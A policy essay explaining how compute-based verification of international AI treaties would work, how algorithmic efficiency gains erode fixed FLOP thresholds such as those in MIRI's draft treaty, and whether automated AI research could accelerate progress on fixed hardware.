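# Software-Only AI Progress and the Verification of AI Agreements by Counting Compute

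## What does compute-based verification check, and why was compute chosen?

Compute-based verification monitors the chips that artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on to check whether states are keeping an AI agreement. Inspectors would count the chips, measure how much work they do, and compare the size of each large project with a limit set by the parties. Researchers have designed these schemes mostly for a possible agreement between the United States and China. None is in force, and much of the equipment they require does not exist yet.

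The schemes can all miss growth in AI capability even when inspectors count compute correctly, because developers keep finding methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Every party could stay within its limit while capability still grew in the way the parties meant to prevent.

Developers train an AI system by passing a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the weights a little at a time until the system predicts the data well. Inference is the use of the finished system, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and "compute" means both that arithmetic and the chips that perform it.

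Training compute is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre processor from the American firm Nvidia that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Analysts express mixed stocks of chips as H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast counts as two. At the H100's speed, a 10^25 FLOP run would take one chip more than 300 years, or 10,000 chips about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

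### Why rivals need proof

Two rival states may both prefer that neither build dangerous AI systems, yet both may build them because each fears being the only one to stop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each protect themselves end up worse off than two who cooperate. Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate if each can detect the other's cheating and punish it in a later round. If detection and punishment come quickly, cheating gains little, and even impatient players can cooperate.

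States demand more proof of compliance when a hidden breach would harm them more. Harack and colleagues recount that governments held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had solved the verification problem. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret germ weapons would seriously threaten them. If states come to see advanced AI as decisive for their security, they will presumably want the stricter standard they applied to chemical weapons.

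Proving compliance can expose secrets, though, because a rival may learn whatever an inspector learns, and AI companies hold weights, training methods and data that are worth stealing. Designers of verification schemes have therefore looked for evidence that shows how much computing a state does while revealing as little as possible about its methods. This makes the schemes easier to accept, but it also keeps inspectors from seeing those methods.

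### Counting the chips

Inspectors first establish how many AI chips a state has and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to do this. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it under present conditions. In the low-tech approach, each state declares its data centres, and international inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal of chips.

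On the high-tech route, the chip's rough location is worked out from its replies to signals from several servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the server sending its signal must have come from within 150 kilometres. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. An attacker who extracts the key can make a machine elsewhere answer in the chip's place.

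Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Intelligence services can add a cross-check from outside. Wasil and colleagues list infrared satellite images, electricity data, customs records and bank transactions, and describe a way to evade each, such as burying a data centre or putting it inside a power plant.

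Inspectors end up with a single figure for the state's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, plus some allowance for chips they have missed. Baker and colleagues point out that verification could stop there if a rule only caps how many chips each party may own, because such a rule does not limit how the chips are used.

### Metering what declared chips do

Most proposals restrict the use of chips as well as their ownership. To check use, inspectors need a method called compute accounting. The operator of a declared site keeps a log of every job its chips have done, and the inspectors look for errors in the log. They can re-run randomly chosen parts of a declared job on computers they trust and check whether the results roughly match. They can also use instruments to look for hidden jobs. Baker and colleagues give three signs of one: declared work runs slower than it should, chips draw more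 power than the declared work needs, or the detailed physical signature of the chips does not fit the declaration.

Inspectors subtract the compute they can account for from the total a site could have used. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available over a thirty-day month. If inspectors can confirm jobs that explain 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 could have supplied at most about 10^24 FLOP. If the agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained compute is at most about a tenth of what a forbidden run would need, and the inspectors clear the site. Ten such months, or one such month at ten sites, would leave enough unexplained compute for a forbidden run.

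Harack and colleagues propose a way to do this without handing over secrets. Hardware at the site would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie an operator to a particular piece of data without disclosing it. The operator would then bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. The checking programs would run there, and only their results would leave the data centre.

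### Comparing training runs with a threshold

A compute threshold is a training size, in FLOP, above which an agreement requires a report or a licence, or forbids the run. Inspectors can calculate the size of a run in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran, or they can use the model's design and the amount of training data, which together determine how many operations training takes. If the two figures agree and fall below the threshold, the run is compliant.

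Even with accurate measurements, inspectors have to tell training from inference, which uses the same chips. They also have to add up the parts of a run that a developer has divided. Harack and colleagues assume that dividing a run reduces efficiency only slightly, so inspectors would need to know whether jobs in different buildings at different times were training the same model.

An inspector who finds that a training run was below the threshold learns that the run was small. The parties want to know that the resulting system is not dangerous, so they rely on a link between size and danger. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this. Their preferred agreement might require a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, but they judge that researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify one, so they use training size instead. MIRI's *Summary* of their report,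 a plain-language version from 2026, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy".

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short 2025 brief by an independent panel, gives the standard arguments for basing verification on compute. Advanced AI requires compute, and the amount used to train leading systems had doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical and easy to notice. Governments can withhold chips more easily than datasets or algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips also have measurable properties, such as speed and memory, that negotiators can limit. Chip production is concentrated in very few companies, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

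Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each of the largest models requires tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. That much hardware and spending is difficult to hide.

Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI by whether each is specific to large-scale AI, so that monitoring it leaves other activities alone, and whether it is physically large. Electricity requires large power plants, but everyone uses it. Researchers are somewhat specific to AI, and many other people could acquire their skills. Data is small and only somewhat specific. Algorithms are nearly as specific as chips, since leading companies increasingly keep proprietary methods for their largest systems, but they take up almost no physical space.

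These are good arguments, but nearly all of them are about how easy compute is to monitor. Only the claim that AI needs compute concerns capability, and it shows that some compute is necessary, but not how much. The amount depends on the algorithms, which the designers of compute-based verification had set aside because they were so hard to observe.

### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues have the most detailed plan. It covers "large-scale" compute, meaning the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Inspectors must confirm that declared jobs were what the operator claimed, that those jobs followed the rules, that no undeclared jobs ran on known chips, and that no large undeclared stocks of chips exist. The plan has six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle accomplish all four tasks alone.

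| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips run only approved system software and sign records of their jobs | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | Methods of analysis are missing; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chip |
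| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments reveal total activity, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Open problems include detecting faked jobs and predicting how much power an honest job should draw |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get safe channels, and perhaps rewards, for reporting violations | Little to build; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
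| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little to build; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Already exists; other countries cannot easily check its findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until the missing research is done. Funding for the field was small when they wrote their paper. They count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one promising family of devices, with perhaps $2 million to $10 million more announced in 2025. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

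Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rules for data centres, which they say states could not verify today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about these devices, because a tap on all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary components. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of approaches need years of research before they can be used, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

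Much of the disagreement is about how well hardware can resist tampering by a government that physically controls it. Chip security has a poor record against far weaker opponents. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's certified security modules. Replacing even 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion at the $30,000 apiece that Baker and colleagues use. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites on built-in verification hardware, estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it is impossible. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on counting chips and on information from employees, with detailed metering added later if the engineering succeeds.

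### What the checks cannot see

Suppose all of it did work. The parties would then know a great deal about physical compute, and they would still need a further step to get from compute to capability. Let C be the physical compute that goes into training a system, in FLOP. Let A be the algorithmic efficiency of the methods, on a scale where the methods of some reference year count as 1. The effective compute E is then:

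E = C × A

With methods ten times as efficient (A = 10), a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what required 10^25 FLOP in the reference year. The formula is simplified, because some methods help large runs more than small ones, which makes A vary with C, but it is enough to show where the problem lies.

Suppose negotiators decide that systems above some level of effective compute, E*, are too dangerous to build. Inspectors cannot measure effective compute, so the treaty instead limits physical compute, C, to a threshold of T FLOP. The two limits are equivalent only if T = E*/A, where A is algorithmic efficiency. In the reference year A is 1, so a treaty that sets T equal to E* works as intended. Each time A doubles, the threshold must halve to enforce the same limit. If negotiators leave it unchanged, the treaty permits twice as much effective compute. How fast A grows is an empirical question,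 but nobody in this literature expects it to stay constant.

The three checks measure C but not A. Counting chips gives a state's capacity, or C per second. Metering gives the chip-hours a site has used, or C over a month or a year. The threshold comparison gives C for a single run. A power meter gives the same reading whether the chips are running last year's training method or one that is ten times better.

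Besides weakening the threshold, a rising A increases what can be trained with the compute inspectors failed to explain. The site with 10,000 H100s had 300,000 unexplained chip-hours, a tenth of a forbidden run. Once A reaches 10, that is enough to train, in one month, the kind of system the threshold was meant to prevent, even though the meters are as accurate as before. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limitation. They think sensors and taps suit situations where a small undeclared fraction of compute is tolerable, which probably means the early stage of an agreement, unless society becomes better able to withstand misuse.

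The plan from Baker and colleagues has operators declare their training code and weights, but they want technology that keeps those declarations confidential and reveals little beyond whether the operator complied. This would limit what inspectors at a declared site could learn about the algorithms. Re-running a job also shows only that the job took place as described. It does not show how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result, which is the comparison A measures. Testing the finished model comes closer because it looks at capability directly, but it works only for models that a state admits to having, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests to be at an early stage.

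The designers of these schemes know about the problem and respond in different ways. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can delay a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems and give defenders time to prepare. They mention limits on chip production, and perhaps on algorithm experiments that use a lot of compute, as a costly way to gain more time. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid, so they look for mechanisms that could cover small data centres and relatively small models. MIRI expects that states will have to widen the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve.

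All of these widen the search. A lower threshold brings in smaller sites and cheaper projects, and eventually consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues describe the best of these cards as nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Compute was attractive to monitor because it was bulky, expensive and specialised, and each reduction in the threshold brings in compute that is less so.

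## How quickly does a compute threshold lose its meaning?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a complete example treaty with articles and commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. But its limits are specific enough to test how long a fixed number of FLOP keeps its meaning.

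The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report it, open the training code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues added it because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty could recall those copies. Under the limit, people could keep using the old models but could not change them much.

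### How MIRI chose the numbers

The draft, like MIRI's earlier report, uses training size as a proxy for capability because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post from November 2025, says that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train ASI. Developers have scaling laws, formulas fitted to small experiments that predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as the training run grows. According to MIRI, these do not settle the question because an error rate on text does not translate into a list of things the model can do. The formulas also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, and both were improving rapidly in 2025.

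MIRI therefore worked from existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI believed that neither these models nor the larger ones of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, and it set the ban threshold a little below the two, at a training cost of roughly a million dollars. It set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

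MIRI calls the result a gamble. It assumes that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train ASI with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty takes effect. It also assumes that illicit research after that date will not make 10^22 FLOP enough, which matters because nobody checks runs below that threshold. MIRI chose a low limit partly because it expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect. The protection this limit gives depends on how fast efficiency rises before and after the treaty begins.

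### Who could change them

Under the treaty described in MIRI's 2026 summary, an expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body would update the compute thresholds. Its Director-General could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body could also test the models produced by approved runs to see whether the limits still make sense.

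This is quick by treaty standards. Even if efficiency rose sixteenfold in a year, it would rise by only about a quarter in thirty days. The weak point is that governments must then consent. A government whose laboratories have just learned to do more with 10^24 FLOP has a reason to refuse a lower limit, and a single refusal restores the old one. However, the same veto protects the treaty against pressure to raise the limits.

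### How fast efficiency rises

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3× to about 60×, and much of the spread comes from studies measuring different things.

The figure that MIRI's draft uses is the oldest. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N (its weights) and its quantity of training data D:

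L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data. They multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year and estimated how fast those factors had grown. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares it with two similar estimates: a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices.

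A second paper by Ho and colleagues, from 2025, used test scores in place of prediction error. They modelled a system's capability C as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is its training compute and b stands for the quality of its software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the old methods would need e^(Δb/k) times more compute to keep up. The central estimate is 6× a year. Since k sits in the exponent, a modest error in it moves the answer a long way, and the researchers had only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, from which to estimate it. Their results ran from 2× to 50× depending on the model family.

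The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, one of the draft treaty's four authors. He used the simplest of the three methods. For each level on a widely used index of ten AI tests, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and drew a line through their compute over time. The slope is the yearly gain at that level. The median across levels was 16×, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a rate between the median and the average. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40× a year.

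The estimated gain was 2× a year at one capability level and nearly 30,000× at another. The second figure is partly due to xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. A rival reached the same level about a week later with far less, and a week is too short for efficiency to improve that much. One critic argued in the comments that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and again got a median of 16×, with a weighted average of 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Two of the critic's other objections still stand. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and some newer models save training compute by using more when they answer.

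Although they had disagreed about the method, the two then made fairly similar forecasts for September 2026, a year after a DeepSeek model had reached a certain score with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected someone to match that score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic expected 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenfold reduction, but warned that the measure overstates true progress.

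Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, compares these studies and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author settles on 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The author also reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill of a model the author helped build. The model assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill showed that without this assumption the growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

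| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| Scher, median, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× | 1.7 |
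| Scher, weighted average, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | as above | 1.1 |

### Which rate applies to a fixed cap

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often confuse. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the largest and most advanced runs, and it matters most for forecasting how capable the leading systems will become. Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to repeat something a developer has already done falls over time.

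For a treaty with a fixed cap, the relevant rate is the catch-up rate. The parties worry that a developer who stays under the cap, or a small hidden project, will come to match systems that only giant runs could produce when the parties signed. The frontier rate describes the largest runs, which parties that comply would no longer be doing.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is reachable, may know something of the method, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded such "distilled" models from their main 2025 estimate to isolate the effect of a system's own training compute. Scher included them, which seems right for a treaty, because under MIRI's draft existing large models would stay in use and a developer below the cap could learn from them.

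The same help runs out at the level of the best existing model, because there is nothing stronger to learn from. Catch-up rates therefore help predict how soon a capped run could match the signing-day frontier, but are much less useful for predicting how soon it could surpass it. MIRI's main aim is to prevent ASI, which its researchers hope lies well above that frontier, though they do not know how far. If it does, a capped developer would need new discoveries to reach it, and the slower estimates would be the better guide to progress beyond the frontier. If systems from the signing year are already close to dangerous, the fast estimates are the main concern.

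### A hundredfold gap

Suppose the largest runs at signing use 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the time t before a legal run can match them is:

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

At 3× a year this gives 4.2 years, at 6× 2.6 years, at 16× about 1.7 years, and at 60× about 1.1 years. A fixed cap lasts about one American presidential term at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest it stops keeping anyone below the signing-day frontier before the parties have had time to settle many disputes.

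The gap between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is also a hundredfold, so the monitoring threshold loses its meaning at the same rate. If software progress is 16× per year, then after 1.7 years a run that nobody has to report can do what the treaty banned when it took effect. After 3.3 years, such a run can match the original 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold may start to lose its meaning before the agreement is signed. MIRI based its numbers on what mid-2025 methods could do and allowed for a delay of one or two years. If software progress is 3× a year, then after a two-year delay a 10^24 FLOP run would be worth 9 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 terms, which is above DeepSeek-V3 but well short of 10^26. At 16× a year, it would be worth more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the buffer would already be gone on the agreement's first day.

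All of this assumes a steady rate of progress, which may not hold. Progress could slow, because past gains may have depended on growth in compute, which a treaty would stop, and the draft would also ban much of the research behind those gains. Automated research could instead speed it up. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at 3× per year. They consider such a jump especially dangerous for a treaty because the parties would have less warning than under a steady decline.

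### How low the threshold can go

If negotiators lowered the threshold in step with efficiency gains, a violator would need less hardware after each cut. The next table shows how much less, assuming an H100 runs without interruption at the draft's rating of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

| Cap on training, in FLOP | Years until needed at 3× a year | Years until needed at 16× a year | Hardware that reaches the cap |
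|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 390 H100s in 30 days |
| 10^23 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 39 H100s in 30 days |
| 10^22 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4 H100s in 30 days |
| 10^21 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 H100 in 12 days |
| 10^20 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 1 H100 in 28 hours |

The draft's second limit applies to any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. It calls such a set a "covered chip cluster" and requires the owner to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they share a site, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more.

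Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without declaration, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, at 50 per cent utilisation. MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it.

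This arrangement works only while a dangerous project needs 10^24 FLOP. After a hundredfold gain in software efficiency, the same sixteen chips can do in a week what took 10^24 FLOP at signing. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster limit would have to shrink along with the threshold. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. At 16× a year, it would fall to one chip after one year.

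Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could keep enforcing the threshold as it falls. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower figures looked increasingly infeasible, though the draft mentions a possible cut to eight. According to MIRI's companion post, even a cluster of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues regard monitoring those as morally undesirable whether or not it would work. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as chips.

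### Gains that the FLOP count misses

So far the example has treated a training run as one quantity of compute that better methods use more efficiently. But developers now build models in several stages, and some of what makes a model capable happens outside the run that a regulator would measure. Epoch AI described this problem in a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The essay's three objections concern existing laws, chiefly the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order no longer in force, but they apply equally to a treaty.

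The first objection is that some FLOP add more capability than others. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, so a simple total worked well. Since then, developers have added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, probably built on its earlier GPT-4o, scored 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems and 77 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 50 and 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, so a regulator's FLOP total would have risen only slightly.

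MIRI's draft handles this better than the laws because it limits post-training separately. DeepSeek used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. A fifth of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is 6 × 10^23, six times the draft's post-training limit. But this limit weakens over time like the others. If reasoning training became six times as efficient in a year, the same gain would then fit within the limit.

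The second objection is that some compute is never counted. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Regulators typically count only the student's run. Developers also use models to write training data. The EU's Act counts the compute this uses, but the American order did not. Regulators do not count the compute used to train separate reward models, which grade a system's answers while it learns. MIRI's definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Writing examples for a student does not adjust the teacher's parameters, so the definition would exclude that compute, although inspectors at a monitored run could at least examine the examples.

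The last objection is that a model can become more capable after training. Its operator can give it a code editor, web search or more time to think, none of which adds to its training FLOP. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic's model writes software with access to outside tools and databases. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would watch for new ways of prompting that draw much better performance from an old model. Lowering a training threshold would not prevent such improvements, which would apply first to the 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit in mid-2025 and that the treaty allows people to keep using.

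It is unclear how much of these gains the yearly rates already include. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so his figures include some of the benefit of longer thinking, but he ignored its cost. He argues that running a model costs little compared with what it can do, and cites a study in which each successful cyberattack program cost about $24. His critic replied that the cost matters for the hardest tasks models can manage. Epoch AI thinks none of the yearly estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

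### Thresholds as a first filter

Epoch AI's joint essay accepts all of this and still defends compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared between companies. The most capable systems will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute. A threshold that only has to pick out which models deserve a closer look does not need to predict exactly what each can do. The essay recommends researching better measures of compute, testing finished models, and adding rules for particular uses of AI or for whole companies alongside rules for models.

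They also think it probably wouldn't be enough for regulators to revise the threshold now and then, because there are so many new ways of using compute and so little is known about how these combine. They say periodic revision would be enough if the only change were better pre-training algorithms.

For a domestic law, the filter argument is strong. The law has to identify the few models that need testing, and the largest runs remain the largest however efficient developers become. A regulator who sets the threshold a little too low or too high will test some models unnecessarily or miss a few that a later rule can cover. MIRI's monitoring band works in a similar way. Inspectors monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which may also have to undergo tests, and the technical body can order a pause if the results look worrying.

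The ban at 10^24, by contrast, is meant to keep every developer below an absolute level of capability, which comparing one run with another cannot do. MIRI acknowledges this in its case for a FLOP limit, which rests on the claim that compute tracks capability best when algorithmic progress is also restricted. Tests cannot solve this problem because undeclared models escape them. If 10^21 FLOP became enough to train a dangerous system, the draft would not require anyone to report such a run, and a cap low enough to cover it would also apply to people who own a single chip.

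## Can automated research produce large gains on fixed hardware?

The yearly estimates measure efficiency gains made by human researchers who had more chips every year. An agreement could freeze the supply of chips, but AI systems may take over much of the research. Each efficiency gain would then let the same chips do more research, and the gains could come faster and faster. Eth and Davidson (2025) call this possibility a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They warn that it would quickly make compute a poor guide to what the leading developers can do.

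### How the loop works

The loop begins when a developer trains a model that can do an AI researcher's job. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that enough chips to train a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect many millions within a few years. The copies look for better training methods, better data and better tools for models to use. If they find a way to run the same AI researcher on half the compute, the chips can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement.

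The effective size of this workforce can be smaller than the number of copies. The first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until they took less compute to run.

Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Eth and Davidson illustrate how these two effects interact with an imaginary lab whose one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the lab's software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress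 keeps slowing.

Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, the lab reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, though nobody knows how far away those are.

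A standard model from the economics of innovation describes both cases:

dA/dt = k × (A × C)^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before. C is now the fixed stock of chips that runs the researchers, so A × C is the research effort they supply, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well extra effort turns into progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, the researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

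Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without any new chips. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The imaginary lab has λ = 1. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, 2^β is 3, so β is 1.58 and r is 0.63. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many, β is 0.58 and r is 1.71.

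C does not appear in the test, so in this model halving the chips cannot turn an explosion into a fizzle. It does halve the loop's initial speed if λ is 1.

Software can improve quickly even if each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in 2025 and guess that full automation might cut it to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings raise efficiency about thirtyfold in under a year.

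### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed r for automated researchers, so estimates of it come from comparing how fast software in a field improved with how fast the field's human workforce grew. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson use an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. After allowing for gains not included in these figures, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, they arrive at a range of roughly 1 to 4.

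All of these figures come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The size of the cut is a judgment, and it changes the conclusion from favouring an explosion to leaving the question open.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* give one indication of how large the cut should be. Part of the benefit of methods that favour large runs appears only when developers use more compute. The notes draw on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that pre-training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew. Had runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to the transformer. Efficiency would then have doubled about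 every 13 months instead of about every 7.

This might suggest that progress on fixed hardware is about half as fast as the record implies. But 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the size that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, and Forethought notes that the evidence could also support the opposite conclusion. If each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile, a freeze at a very large scale could leave automated researchers many methods to find.

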